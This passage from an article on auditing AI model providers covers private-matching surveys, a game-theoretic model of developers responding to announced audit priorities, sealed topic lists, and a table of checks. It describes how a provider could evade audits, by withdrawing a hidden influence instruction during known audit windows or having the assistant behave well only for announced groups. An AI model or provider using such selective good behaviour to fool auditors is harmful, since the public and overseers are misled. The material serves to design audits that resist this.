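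For an influence audit, the equivalent is to assign versions to millions of accounts and survey a few thousand people whom the provider can't identify. Private matching makes this possible, as long as the provider doesn't learn which of its users are on the survey organization's list. To avoid detection, the provider would then have to remove the hidden instruction for nearly everyone. It could still do so temporarily if it knew the audit dates, but the auditor can avoid giving that warning by surveying a panel all year.

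### When the provider knows the priorities

An auditor can't examine everything equally well, and the developer may fix only what the auditor examines closely. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game. The auditor publishes noisy statistics on several harms and announces how it will divide its limited privacy budget and follow-up effort among them. The developer sees this division and decides how much work to do on each harm, trying to keep both its costs and its visible harm low.

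They measure the outcome with an observability gap, which adds up, across all the harms,

importance × (1 − visibility) × harm that remains.

Visibility is the share of follow-up effort multiplied by a score for how informative the noisy statistic is. The gap helps compare audit designs but does not estimate how much harm goes undetected.

In their example, three harms each start at a size of 1, and the first is three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor splits a total ε of 3 and its follow-up effort equally among them, each harm has a visibility of 0.211. The developer does a little work on all three, which reduces each to 0.838. The gap is 5 × 0.789 × 0.838, or about 3.31.

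Suppose the auditor puts 60 percent of its follow-up effort and an ε of 2.4 into the most important harm. The developer concentrates on that harm and reduces it to 0.687, while the other two remain at 0.952. The gap falls 17 percent to 2.74, mostly because the auditor sees the most important harm better. The remaining harm, weighted by importance, falls by only 5 percent, and without the weights it rises slightly.

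Burnat and Davidson also wrote a program that searches for a good division by predicting the developer's response. Compared with equal division, it reduced the gap by 5 to 14 percent when all harms were equally important, and by 20 to 44 percent when they weren't. At the smallest privacy budget tested, it made little difference. These were simulations in which the developer responded exactly as Burnat and Davidson assumed, and nobody has shown that real companies respond that way. They also assumed the developer can't alter the program that adds noise and publishes the statistics, so their model doesn't cover a provider that tampers with the results.

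The earlier advice to name subgroups before collecting data can help a provider game the audit. If an auditor announces that it will study the assistant's influence on older users' views of UBI, the provider can make the assistant behave well with older users and on UBI. The auditor can avoid this by depositing a sealed list of topics and groups with a third party and opening it when the survey ends. The list still prevents the auditor from searching the data for a convenient result, and the provider doesn't learn in advance what will be studied.

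The table shows which failures each check can catch.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor draws the versions | Handpicked groups and false labels | Missing users, or a version the provider never delivered |
| Test accounts with known versions | Delivery of the wrong version | Tampering with a few accounts, or accounts the provider recognizes |
| Independent panel | Missing users, and special treatment of known participants | Gaps that the panel shares |
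| Limits on each answer, with random invitations | Excessive influence by a few people, and mass sign-ups by accomplices | Invited people who lie within the limits |
| Proof of honest noise | A changed total that the publisher blames on noise | False answers and versions |
| Public code in an enclave | A changed program | False inputs, or a proof forged with physical access |
| Sealed list of topics and groups | Selective good behavior | A provider that guesses the list |
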